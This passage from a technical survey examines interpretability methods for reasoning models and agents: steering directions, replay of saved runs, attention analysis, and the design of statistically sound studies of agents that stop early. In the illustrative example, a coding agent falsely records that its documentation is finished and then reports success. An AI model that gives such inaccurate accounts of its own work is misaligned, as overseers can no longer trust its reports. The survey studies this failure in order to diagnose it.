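Nguyen and colleagues then searched for a direction in the residual stream that separates finishing from looping. They gave a pruned model the beginning of a correct solution, up to a point $b$ where the answer was already clear, and generated many continuations. For each layer, they averaged the activations of the continuations that closed their reasoning ($\mu_b^+$) and of those that ran to the token limit ($\mu_b^-$). The direction is the average difference over all starting points $\mathcal{B}$:

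$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}} (\mu_b^+ - \mu_b^-)$$

Taking the difference within each starting point removes whatever is specific to the problem. The directions from versions of the same model with different amounts of pruning had cosine similarities of 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means two directions are identical. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.01 or 0.02, so the agreement looks very strong.

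The shuffled-label control shows that random directions are much too easy a comparison. For each of 15 pairs of model versions, the researchers randomly reassigned the labels "finished" and "unfinished" in one version, recomputed its direction and compared it with the true direction from the other version. They repeated this 200 times per pair. Depending on the pair, the average similarity was 0.32 to 0.43 and the 95th percentile was 0.68 to 0.82, so a similarity of 0.7 could arise with meaningless labels. The real similarities were still significantly higher than the shuffled ones in all 15 pairs (largest $p = 0.030$).

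Another control replaced the labels with a random division of the starting points that was the same for both versions but unrelated to stopping. The resulting directions had average similarities of 0.35 to 0.81, always lower than those of the real directions. The researchers also used a direction from one version to classify continuations from another. In 29 of 30 tests, it did better than at least 95% of shuffled directions. Shuffled directions often classified well too, so a high score would have meant little without this comparison.

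These controls show that the direction is related to finishing, but not that it represents a decision to finish, because the averages include text written after the continuations diverged. One group contains concluding sentences and the other contains repetition, and the direction may reflect that difference in content. Using only activations from the shared text would not help, since they are identical in both groups. It would be better to record activations at the start of each new paragraph and test whether they predict what the model does next.

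Nguyen and colleagues tested the direction's causal effect by adding it to the residual stream at every token. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with 60% of the weights removed, average accuracy on mathematics and code rose from 44.0% to 47.1%. The share of finished attempts rose from 80% to 89% on MATH-500 and from 39% to 44% on AIME. Forbidding long repeated phrases instead raised the share of finished AIME attempts to 70%, but lowered average accuracy slightly, to 43.5%.

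The steering experiment added a vector at every token that was between half and twice as long as a typical activation in the chosen layer. Because this change is so large, the experiment doesn't show that movement along this direction normally makes the models finish. Shuffled labels were used as a control for the similarity and classification tests. The corresponding control for steering would add a vector of the same length computed from shuffled labels.

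Researchers could apply the same method to early stopping by subtracting the direction just before an agent quits. The result would be more informative if the agent then completed the missing work than if it only produced more text.

### Answers that settle before the reasoning ends

A model can reach its answer long before it stops. With 60% of the 7B model's weights pruned, 41.4% of its unfinished attempts at MATH-500 contained the correct answer in the reasoning. In those attempts, the answer first appeared after a median of 13% of the text, or about 2,100 tokens, and the model then continued to the length limit.

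Li, Cai and colleagues report something similar in unpruned models. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they cut off the reasoning at different points and made the model answer. Accuracy levelled off after about 60% of the reasoning, but at that point roughly a thousand tokens were still more likely to come next than the end-of-think token. They call this delay "cognitive lag".

How early the answer settles depends on the task. On BBH, cutting the 7B model's reasoning to three quarters of its length lowered accuracy only from 65.9% to 65.7%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the same cut lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 57.6%. Average accuracy can also stay the same while answers to individual problems change late, if about as many become wrong as become right. A better measure would record, for each problem, the first point after which the forced answer never changes.

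*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* argues that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop and that the usual ways of sampling text obscure this. An answer that settles early is weaker evidence on its own, because an outside observer who knows the final answer can see that it no longer changes. The model would need internal information that the answer is settled, and that information would have to affect the end-of-think token.

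*The termination circuit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a model stops thinking when a late feed-forward layer detects that the model has just stated an answer and that the answer matches the value the model computed. The proposed mechanism does not depend on whether the reasoning is sufficient, so a model can keep thinking for a long time simply because it has not yet written down its answer. The post reports the same mechanism in Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small-24B on MATH-500.

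This would fit the observation that an answer often comes just before a natural exit. Koh and colleagues found that when R1-Distill-14B solved MATH-500 problems without interruption, 78% of its reasoning phases ended with an answer in the requested format. The figure was 24% on GSM8K and 9% on GPQA, so any such mechanism must also detect answers stated in other ways, or other mechanisms must also trigger exits.

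If the post is right, a feed-forward layer makes the decisive comparison between the stated answer and the value the model has computed, though attention may deliver the stated answer to that layer. Attention maps could then look the same whether or not the two values match. Under this mechanism, a model might also stop too early if it states a wrong intermediate result that passes the check. An analyst could test this by inserting a premature answer into the reasoning, once with the value the model has computed and once with a different value, and comparing the probability of the end-of-think token.

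### The missing experiment on a natural early stop

None of these experiments starts with a run that the model itself ended too soon. A test of why models stop early would need to start with runs in which the agent sent a closing message, no limit or exit method ended the run, and an outside check found unfinished work. For example, an agent might stop once the tests pass, even though the task also required written documentation.

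To find when stopping became likely, the analyst first generates continuations from the start of each turn and records the share that end before the documentation exists. If that share jumps from 10% to 80% after one tool result, the relevant attention weights are in the rows between that result and the agent's first statement that it has finished.

The analyst then needs similar runs in which the agent went on to write the documentation. Comparing the two groups at the same stage, with contexts of similar length, shows whether attention to the documentation requirement was lower before an early stop. If it was, the analyst can add just enough bias to close that gap. The reverse test lowers attention by the same amount in runs that would have continued. A control would give the same extra attention to an unrelated line in the task description.

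The bias might also make the agent continue regardless of whether any work remains. To detect this, the analyst should apply it to runs in which the documentation is already complete. Let $s$ be the stopping rate without the bias and $s'$ the rate with it. The effect specific to unfinished work is

$$(s_{\text{unfinished}} - s'_{\text{unfinished}}) - (s_{\text{finished}} - s'_{\text{finished}})$$

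Suppose the bias lowers the stopping rate from 60% to 40% in unfinished runs and from 95% to 75% in finished ones. The difference between the two drops is zero, so the bias has only made the agent less likely to stop, whether or not the work is finished. If the rate in finished runs stays at 95%, the difference is 20 percentage points, and the agent is responding to the missing work.

Even then, the analyst should check whether the agent writes the documentation. An agent that wrongly treated the documentation as finished might read the requirement again, repeat that it was complete and stop one turn later. The early stop would then have come from an error in tracking its progress, which more attention to the goal would not have corrected.

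## Explaining decisions that form over many turns

An agent's decision to stop can result from a mistake it made several turns earlier. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program and document the change. In turn 4 it wrongly writes in its notes that the documentation is finished. In turn 9 it reads the notes, reports success and stops. A patching experiment on turn 9 might correctly find attention heads that attend to the note and raise the probability of a closing message, but it would not show why the agent wrote the false note in turn 4.

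Aghzal and colleagues point out that an agent can make a wrong decision and then carry out several steps correctly before anything visibly fails. An analyst who starts from the visible failure may therefore study the wrong turn.

### Why a fixed comparison breaks down

Activation patching needs matched prompts, which a researcher can write when studying a single response. Matched pairs rarely occur in an agent's run because the agent and its environment produce most of the text.

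By turn 9, the context contains everything from turn 4 plus several more replies and tool results. Copying an activation from turn 4 into turn 9 would transfer the effect of not having that later text, along with whatever the analyst wanted to test. Copying between two runs of the same task has the same problem once the agent has read different files in each.

The environment also responds to the intervention. If a patch in turn 5 makes the agent open a different file, the patched and unpatched runs have different inputs from turn 6 onwards. Any difference in the final outcome then combines the effects of the patch and the new file. The environment can also change independently of the patch. Aghzal and colleagues give the example of a website update, after which the same computation inside the model can lead to a different outcome.

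When the cause lies in an earlier turn, patching the failing turn shows only how the model handled the context it had. In the documentation example, the heads copied the note accurately. Weakening those heads might prevent this failure, but it might also make the agent worse at reading true notes.

It helps to separate two effects of an intervention $z$ at turn $t$. With the history $h_t$ fixed, its effect on the next action is

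$$\Delta_{\text{next}} = P(a_t \mid do(z), h_t) - P(a_t \mid h_t)$$

If the run then continues from environment state $E_t$, its effect on failure is

$$\Delta_{\text{run}} = P(\text{fail} \mid do(z), h_t, E_t) - P(\text{fail} \mid h_t, E_t)$$

Patching can measure $\Delta_{\text{next}}$ in an agent much as it does in any language model. Measuring $\Delta_{\text{run}}$ requires new runs, because the original log doesn't show what would have happened after a different action.

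### Replaying a run from a saved state

To replay a run, the analyst needs the exact context at the chosen turn, the harness settings, and a copy of the environment, including files, databases and running programs. Every new branch starts from the same $h_t$ and $E_t$. If the analyst runs 100 branches with an intervention and 100 without it, any difference between the groups comes from the intervention or from chance. Individual branches still diverge, so the analyst compares the two sets of outcomes instead of matching two runs token by token.

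As with early stops, comparing continuations from successive turns can help locate the cause of a failure. Let $F$ be the share of branches that fail from a given point. The change in $F$ over one turn has two parts:

$$F(h_{t+1}) - F(h_t) = \underbrace{F(h_t, a_t) - F(h_t)}_{\text{the agent's action}} + \underbrace{F(h_{t+1}) - F(h_t, a_t)}_{\text{the result it received}}$$

Suppose 20% of branches fail when they start just before the agent decides to run a test suite, and 25% fail when they start after that decision but before the result arrives. An unreliable test then passes by mistake, and 80% of the branches that start from that result fail. Almost all of the increase came from the false result. With 100 branches at each point, the rise from 20% to 25% could easily be chance.

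Replaying recorded tool results takes fewer resources than restoring the environment, but it works only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If the agent requests a file it did not open in the original run, the log contains no result to replay. Live websites and sent emails are harder to handle because nobody can return them to their earlier state.

### Web agents that name missing page elements

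In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested standard interpretability tools on a web agent. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 tasks on live websites, with at most 10 page interactions per task. For each page, the software listed the available actions and told the model to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions the model wrote, 32.6% named page elements that were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link.

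The researchers first looked for the components responsible for hallucinated actions. They amplified feed-forward layers one at a time, added noise to individual heads, and then scaled groups of both. The best of several dozen combinations tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Valid actions were about twice as common, so at those rates the share of hallucinated actions would fall only from 32.6% to about 31.3%. Tripling the output of the heads in layer 27 as well broke 27.6% of valid actions.

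They then tested which part of the input most affected the model's choice. When the model had wrongly written "Search", adding noise to the list of actions reduced that word's average probability to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description left it at 0.67. Restoring the clean state in layer 27, the model's last layer, recovered 0.36 of the lost probability. However, restoring the final state at the position that predicts the word returns the original answer almost by definition, so this result gives little evidence about where the model made the choice.

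In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element name in an earlier step, so it could recover the name from its history when the list was corrupted. An experiment that corrupted only the list would wrongly suggest that the model did not need the name.

Creating matched runs was also difficult. The researchers removed the model's chosen action from the list and ran the model again. It hallucinated in only 38% of these cases. By the next step, the model chose the same action in the original and altered runs 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached in the two runs had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

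Aghzal and colleagues conclude that agents violate two assumptions behind standard methods: that a few components and positions account for a behaviour, and that the comparison stays fixed from step to step. They want benchmarks and causal methods designed for whole runs.

A critic could accept the problem with comparing later steps but still question how much the other results show. The study covers one 7B model, which is much smaller than the models behind today's leading agents. Its interventions were also crude. Multiplying one feed-forward layer's output by ten turned a valid element name into a long string of zeros, unlike the plausible but invalid names the model normally produces. Even if such methods find no small mechanism, a more precise method might still find one.

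The study's own steering experiment supports this objection. Adding one direction to the residual stream in layer 17, just before the model named a page element, fixed 85% of hallucinated actions and broke 7% of valid ones. Intervening in one layer at one position was therefore often enough to change the model's choice. Aghzal and colleagues respond that this does not show which components or inputs normally produce the choice. The direction's effect also depended on the prompt's format. It fixed only 58% of hallucinated actions when they changed the list of actions from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list.

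The 85% figure also needs some caution. The reported percentages imply that the test included only about 41 hallucinated actions, and an action counted as fixed if it appeared on the list, even if it didn't help with the task.

A probe predicted hallucinations before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. The model might already have settled on an unavailable action, or the probe might have detected pages with no obvious next step, where hallucinations are more likely.

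Patching is still possible within one step, even though runs diverge. An analyst could save the context and replace one listed action with another of the same length, which is a smaller change than deleting the action. The comparison would be valid for the next action, but not for anything the agent did afterwards.

Aghzal and colleagues compared the largest attention weight that each head gave to any token in valid and hallucinated actions, and found the largest differences in layer 22. But their interventions changed the strength of the heads' outputs, not which tokens the heads attended to. The study therefore can't establish whether the model hallucinated because it failed to attend to the list.

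### Low attention and the removal of old search results

Search agents collect large amounts of text that they may never need again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, tested the effect of removing it from the context. Their harness replaced all but the five most recent tool results with a short placeholder, but kept all the agent's reasoning, tool calls and error messages. The agent could reopen a page after its text had been removed.

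The researchers measured attention in unmasked runs of three models, at the first token of each reasoning step and averaged over layers. The agents' earlier reasoning received 53.7% of the attention and tool results received 25.6%, although tool results made up more than 85% of the content tokens. Per token, the reasoning received roughly 12 times as much attention as the tool results. About 65% of the attention to tool results went to the most recent tenth of the earlier turns.

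Zhang and colleagues infer that masking is relatively safe because it removes text the model has mostly stopped attending to. The table shows some of their results on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents. All four models used the same search system.

| Model | Accuracy without masking | Accuracy with masking | Change (points) | Extra tool calls per question |
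|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 72.5% | 76.2% | +3.7 | 21.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 | 68.7 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 | 48.3 |

Across all tested combinations of model and search system on this benchmark, the change ranged from +11.7 to −1.1 points. Even when the overall change was close to zero, masking could change many individual answers. Masking corrected about as many answers as it made wrong for GPT-OSS-120B, and about three for every one it made wrong for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

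Low average attention to older results did not guarantee that they could be removed safely. They still received about 9% of all attention, and an answer can depend on one number in an old page. An average over layers and runs can hide both a head that attends to such a number and the few questions that depend on it. The researchers also measured attention at the start of reasoning steps, but the agent might need the old page only when it writes its final answer.

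Attention to old reasoning has a similar problem. It rose again for the earliest turns, and Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model rereading its initial plan. They consider an attention sink unlikely because they summed attention over whole segments. But the sum for a segment includes any sink inside it, so a sink could still explain the rise.

The extra tool calls make the gains hard to interpret. Masking may help because old text distracts the model, or because a shorter context leaves room for more searching. Some unmasked runs may also have ended because they ran out of context, so the log has to record whether the agent chose to stop or hit the limit. Giving both agents the same number of tool calls would remove part of the difference between them. A more direct test would replay one saved context with and without the old results and compare the next action. Replacing the old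 results with placeholders of the same length would keep the context length constant.

Extra calls cannot explain every result. On GAIA, a benchmark that used live web search, masking lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 4.8 points, or only about five questions, without increasing its average number of calls. The same model gained 8 points on xBench-DeepSearch, another live-web benchmark.

The experiment changed the text but not the attention weights. It tests whether agents need old tool results, and the attention measurements offer one possible reason for the answer. Blocking attention to the old results while leaving them in the text would test that reason.

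### Preferences that settle during the reasoning

A decision can also form gradually within one turn. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world, where the agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each prompt showed the complete grid and whether the agent held the key, but none of its earlier moves. The experiment therefore shows how the model makes one decision, but not how it carries a plan between turns.

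The researchers interrupted the model at up to 80 points in its reasoning and made it choose a direction. They defined commitment as the first point after which the preferred direction never changed. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model also clearly committed in the text, the preference almost always settled first, with a median lead of 523 tokens. The attention that could have influenced such a decision may therefore come long before the sentence that announces it.

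The 49% figure does not identify a moment when the model decided. Any sequence of preferences has a last change, even if the model is choosing at random. The preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, and the changes gradually became less common. When the model gave its eventual choice a probability above 0.9, its preference still had an 8.9% chance of changing again.

Wrong beliefs about the grid did not explain most of these changes. The model answered six questions about the current state before and after each of 682 changes of preference, and at least one answer switched between correct and incorrect in only 2.1% of cases. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately, so misreading the environment would not explain those failures.

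Next, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that had originally followed the prompt. This happened even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning. The opening of the reasoning often describes the grid, so the model may have relied on a description of the wrong grid rather than the prompt.

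The researchers could also redirect the choice by adding one sentence saying that the model should double-check and that its second choice was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched to the suggested move every time. When that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred direction in 9.6% of cases overall.

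Changing the model's internal state had much less effect. Applying a steering direction to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal size. Replacing the whole state of those 12 tokens with the state from another decision redirected 20.8% of cases at the best layer tested. A trained readout could predict well from the same 12 tokens how decided the model was.

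The text can affect the action only through internal states, so this result does not show that text controls the action and internal states do not. The two interventions also differ greatly in size. The median reasoning was 1,480 tokens long, so transplanting even a tenth of it usually replaced far more than 12 tokens. When the researchers replaced the state of the last 12 tokens, later layers could still attend to the original reasoning before them. A fairer comparison would replace the activations at all the reasoning tokens, or limit the text change to the last 12. Okcu and colleagues say that their results apply only to the interventions they tested.

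The study includes one small measurement of attention. In layer 15, the position that produced the forced choice gave slightly more attention to the newest sentence when the preference had just changed (0.08 percentage points more per token, over 67 matched pairs). The researchers call this result observational because they did not change the attention to see whether the preference would stay the same.

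### When repeated runs converge

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for commitment across whole runs. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions about 10 times each. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires information from several documents. They then compared the model's internal states at the fourth step across runs of the same question. The more similar the states were, the less the runs' final lengths varied (correlation −0.35).

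The retrieved documents explain much of this relationship. Runs that had retrieved similar text also varied less in length, and that correlation was stronger, at −0.63. After the researchers controlled for text similarity, the internal states no longer had a clear relationship with variation in length (partial correlation 0.09). On hard questions, there was no relationship even without this control.

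The measure also does not show whether a commitment was premature. Internal states were about as similar on questions where the agent repeatedly gave the same wrong answer as on questions it usually got right. To call a commitment premature, a researcher would have to show that the agent committed before it found or used evidence that should have changed its answer. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they did not observe this.

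In a further experiment, all the runs shared the same context up to step 3. The researchers then gave each run an instruction to commit to a strategy, a neutral text of the same length, or nothing. The instruction reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with the neutral text and by 15% compared with adding nothing, though the 15% reduction was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither text improved accuracy. The neutral text made the internal states more similar, but the runs became, if anything, more varied. Similar states can therefore simply reflect similar words.

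Mehta and Datta propose a replay in which every run receives the same documents but can reason freely. If internal states still predicted how much the runs varied, the shared documents could not be the whole explanation. Their study did not measure or change attention.

### Do later turns use more layers?

In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) skipped one layer at a time at different turns of an agent's run and measured the effect on later layers and tokens. In the first turn, the effects were mostly local. By the fourth turn, skipping a layer affected many more of the layers after it, and the middle and deep layers had more influence on later tokens. They conclude that agents use more of their depth as their reasoning becomes more complex.

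The context also gets longer with each turn, which could increase the measured dependence between layers. The measure takes the largest effect that one layer has on another at any position. If large effects occur independently at one position in 1,000, the chance of at least one is 63% in a context of 1,000 tokens and over 99% in one of 5,000. The measured dependence would then rise even if the model processed every token in the same way.

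Cui and Luo found the same pattern in separate groups of tasks. They found it again when they passed runs written by a Minimax model through Qwen3, so the pattern is not specific to a model reading its own writing. But the context grew in all these runs. Adding irrelevant text to the first turn until it was as long as the fourth would separate the effect of length from the effect of the task's demands.

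Skipping a layer removes its attention heads and its feed-forward network together. The researchers also compared the direction of the attention blocks' outputs between early and late turns, but they did not measure attention weights or change which tokens the heads attended to. Their experiment therefore can't show which earlier turns the model used.

### Attention as a guide to repairing memory

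Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, gave agents a saved example of a similar task as memory. They ranked attention heads by how much attention each gave to the relevant part of the memory just before an important step. Disabling the highest-ranked heads removed most of the memory's benefit, while disabling random heads had only a minor effect. This is good evidence that the selected heads help the agents use the memory, although disabling a head removes everything it does, not just its reading of that part.

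The researchers also removed the fifth of the memory that received the most attention from these heads, and performance clearly dropped. Removing the fifth that received the least attention had little effect. The attention scores therefore helped predict which parts of the memory were useful. But the test removed the text for every head, so the drop could partly come from other heads that used the same parts.

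After a failure, the repair method, AGMR, has a separate language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) read the log, pick the earliest critical error and name the memory segment that should have helped. In a second call, the same model receives the attention scores and rewrites the memory, for example by making the relevant segment more prominent if it received little attention. The system then reruns the task and keeps the new memory only if the result is good enough.

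The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

| Agent model | Original memory | Repair without the attention step | Full AGMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1% | 37.3% | 47.8% |

The attention step added 3.7 points for Qwen (five of 134 tasks) and 10.5 points for Llama (14 tasks). The full method also did better on the two other benchmarks. However, the comparison removes the whole second step, including an extra call to a strong model, so it does not isolate the value of the attention scores. A better control would keep the second step but give it attention scores from a different run.

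The method also depends on a language model to find the critical error, which can be hard when the cause lies many turns before the visible failure. Running the task again is a sensible check on that diagnosis, but one success is weak evidence if the agent's behaviour varies between runs, and allowing several attempts makes a lucky success more likely. Running the agent many times from the same starting state, with both the old and new memories, would show how much the repair itself helped.

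### The "Attention Latch"

The least direct evidence comes from Shehata and Li's *Beyond the Attention Stability Boundary* (2026). They argue that agents sometimes follow an old instruction after the user has changed it because earlier text dominates the model's attention. They call this the "Attention Latch". To test it, they gave models from four companies long conversations in which the user changed a request, and used another language model to judge whether the reply followed the change.

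In the hardest test, the model had to connect three facts from 10,000 tokens of system logs, with misleading instructions from the old request nearby. GPT 5.4 followed the new request in 0.1% of cases. The success rate was 71.6% when one model wrote a procedure and a smaller model followed it, and 100% when GPT 5.4 could criticise and correct its own first answer.

Shehata and Li interpret the perfect score as proof that the original failure was one of attention, because the model evidently had the ability to solve the task. But a second pass gives the model more computation and a new instruction to look for mistakes, so it could equally correct a misunderstanding of which request applied, a hasty answer or a failure to combine the facts. The score shows that the model can solve the task under better conditions, as each of these explanations predicts.

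Two of their other results are also hard to explain as a simple failure of attention. They examined 50 failed cases and report that in every one the model had found the new request but not acted on it. In a separate test, they placed the old and new requests at equal distances from the middle of the context, and the model followed the new one 90% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that position did not cause the failures, but it shows just as clearly that an old request does not usually override a new one.

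Shehata and Li tested how often agents follow a changed request and which procedures help, but they did not measure or change any attention weights. Testing the explanation would require an open model that makes the same error. Researchers could save the context just before the model replies, measure its attention to both requests, and then shift attention from the old request to the new one by the difference found between failed and successful runs.

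## Designing and judging a complete study

This section's example is a study of an agent that stops too soon. The agent and results are invented, but the sample-size arithmetic applies to real studies.

A search agent answers questions from a fixed collection of documents. Its task description includes the line "Confirm the answer in two independent sources", but the agent often answers after finding only one. An engineer plots the attention weights, sees the weight on that line fall during the run, and proposes that this fall makes the agent stop.

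### The stopping measure and the rival causes

The researchers first define an early stop as an answer that the agent sends before it has opened two independent pages that support it. Runs ended by a limit or an exit method are excluded. A program checks the opened pages against a list that people made in advance, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's account of its progress.

Every comparison starts at the end of the tool result that contains the first supporting page. The agent then has 20 more turns. Runs that use all 20 go in a separate category, because otherwise an intervention that made the agent search endlessly would look like a success. Without intervention, 40% of runs stop early.

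The researchers then list other possible causes and what each one predicts.

| Possible cause | Attention to the requirement before an early stop, at equal length | Change that should reduce early stops |
|---|---|---|
| Falling attention | Lower than in runs that continue | Raising the attention alone |
| Long context | About the same | Shortening the context, but not raising the attention alone |
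| The agent counts two copies of one article as two sources | About the same | Telling the agent that the pages are copies |
| Confidence in the answer | About the same | Making the first page less conclusive |
| The harness invites an answer after each result | About the same | Removing the invitation |

Several of these causes could act together. A long context could also act by lowering attention, which needs a separate test.

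Before looking at the test data, the researchers write down these predictions, the rule for choosing heads, the size of the intervention and the planned analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that psychology adopted pre-registration and larger samples after many of its findings failed to replicate, and argues that interpretability now needs its own safeguards.

### Choosing heads

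The researchers have 800 questions on which the agent finds a first supporting page. They randomly assign 450 to an exploration set and 350 to a test set. In the exploration set, they compare runs that stop early with runs that continue, measuring the weight on the requirement for each of the 1,024 attention heads in the agent's model.

If no head mattered, this search would still produce about 51 false positives at the 5% level, as calculated earlier. The weights of different heads tend to rise and fall together, which leaves the average at 51 but makes the count vary more between studies, so even 80 positive results might be due to chance. The researchers can measure this variation by repeatedly shuffling the labels "stopped" and "continued" among comparable runs and rerunning the search each time.

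A threshold of $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005, would keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it would miss many weak effects. The researchers instead take the eight heads with the largest differences, average their weights, and test that average once on the 350 new questions.

The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they did not correct for the number of tests, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reproduces the problem with a version of BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, and a probe predicted sentiment with some success.

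Correcting for multiple tests would remove correlations that arise by chance, but not an effect that is well above chance and no larger than in a random network. The researchers therefore also pass the saved runs through a copy of the agent's model with random weights. If attention in that copy predicts stopping nearly as well as attention in the trained model, the prediction probably comes from the length or layout of the text.

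### Matching runs and setting the dose

In the exploration set, the eight heads give the requirement an average weight of 0.012 before early stops and 0.028 in runs that continue. But the runs that stop early also have longer contexts, so the researchers pair each one with a continuing run at the same turn whose context length is within 5%. After matching, the averages are 0.012 and 0.020, so differences in turn and length accounted for half of the original gap. The researchers exclude runs without a suitable match and report how many they excluded.

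An attention bias of about 0.5 closes the remaining gap. The researchers apply it in the eight heads from the starting point until the agent answers or finds a second source, then measure the weights again to check that they stay within the range seen in ordinary runs. They also check the heads' combined outputs, because Grant and colleagues found that activations often left their natural range under many kinds of intervention. Finally, the researchers run the reverse test, lowering the weight by the same amount in runs that would have continued.

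### Sham targets

Three sham interventions test whether any benefit depends on these heads reading this requirement:

- The same eight heads give more attention to an unrelated line, "Give the answer in one sentence". The researchers adjust the bias so that this line gains as much weight as the requirement did.
- Eight other heads from the same layers, with similar starting weights, give more attention to the requirement.
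- The original eight heads get the original boost, but the line now asks for one source instead of two.

The third sham uses the same heads and position and changes only the requirement stated in the line. If the boost still makes the agent look for a second source, the effect doesn't come from the requirement's content.

### How many runs

The researchers save the context and search state at the starting point for each of the 350 test questions. From each saved state, they run one branch without an intervention and one with each intervention.

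Suppose a fall in early stops from 40% to 30% is the smallest improvement worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size), the number of independent runs per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.4(0.6) + 0.3(0.7)\big]}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 350$$

Detecting a fall to 35% would take about 1,470 runs per arm. With 50 runs per arm, the study would detect a fall to 30% less than a fifth of the time. Because the arms share the same saved states, some differences between questions cancel out, so 350 runs per arm is probably more than the study needs.

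The researchers must also compare the boost with the shams directly. If the boost lowers early stops to 30% and a sham lowers them to 37%, the boost may differ significantly from no intervention while the sham doesn't. That wouldn't show that the boost works better than the sham. Detecting the difference between 30% and 37% would take about 710 runs per arm.

Counting tokens instead of runs would make the sample seem much larger than it is. All the tokens in a run share the same question, documents and earlier text, and the run has only one ending. Suppose researchers measure attention at 500 positions in each of 20 runs, and a fifth of the variation in weight is between runs ($\rho = 0.2$). For estimating the average weight, the 10,000 measurements are worth only

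$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10{,}000}{1 + (500 - 1)\times 0.2} \approx 99$$

independent ones. More positions per run could never raise this above 100. For estimating how often the agent stops, there are only 20 observations. Repeated branches from one saved state overlap in the same way, so 10 branches from each of 35 questions are not equivalent to one branch from each of 350.

### Does attention carry the effect?

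A successful boost shows that attention can change stopping. To test whether attention explains the effect of a long context, the researchers add 8,000 tokens of irrelevant search results before the starting point. Early stops rise from 40% to 50%, and the weight on the requirement falls. They then keep the long context but restore the weight to its value in the short one. If early stops drop to 46%, attention in these heads carries

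$$\frac{50 - 46}{50 - 40} = 40\%$$

of the effect of length. With 350 runs per arm, however, the 10-point rise is itself uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the 40% is only a rough estimate. The difference in logits between answering and searching again, measured at the same position in every branch, would usually be more precise. The researchers also lower the weight in the short context, because testing in only one direction can miss interactions with other components.

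Finally, they repeat the study with another model and another harness, changing one at a time. Head 12 in one model has no natural counterpart in another, so they reuse the rule for selecting heads instead of the list of heads. They record in advance the prediction that the effect should be weaker in a harness that restates the requirement every turn. The repeat needs as many runs as the original, because a failure to replicate in 50 runs would be weak evidence against the effect.

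### What each result permits

| Result | Strongest justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| The weight is lower before early stops, but not after matching | Attention to the requirement is lower in the later or longer runs where early stops are more common. |
| The weight is lower after matching, in the test set | Lower attention to the requirement predicts early stopping at the same turn and length. |
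| The boost cuts early stops from 40% to 30% and clearly outperforms every sham | A normal-sized increase in these heads' attention to the requirement reduces early stopping in this agent. |
| Lowering the weight in runs that would continue causes early stops, and the shams do not | A normal-sized fall in this attention is enough to cause some early stops. |
| The boost and the shams work equally well | Changing attention at this point reduces early stopping, but there is no evidence that the requirement matters. |
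| Only a bias of 4 or more works | Attention can control stopping, but the study found no effect of differences as small as those in ordinary runs. |
| The agent searches longer but rarely finds a second source | The boost delays the answer without completing the task. |
| Early stops are 40% without the boost and 39% with it, with 350 runs per arm | The boost probably does not reduce early stops by 10 points or more. |
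| The same percentages, with 50 runs per arm | The study is too small to tell. |
| Restoring the weight removes part of the effect of length | Attention in these heads carries part of that effect. |
| The effect appears in one model, and a study of equal size rules out a similar effect in another | The explanation applies to the first model and does not generalise to the second. |

In the row with 350 runs per arm and almost no difference, the 95% confidence interval extends from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. It rules out the 10-point fall that the study was designed to detect, but not a smaller benefit. No result in the table establishes a full mechanism.

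### Would another sample give the same circuit?

A circuit is a set of model components and connections thought to carry out a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested whether automated methods find the same circuit twice. It used GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on up to three simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and compared the circuits' connections by Jaccard overlap.

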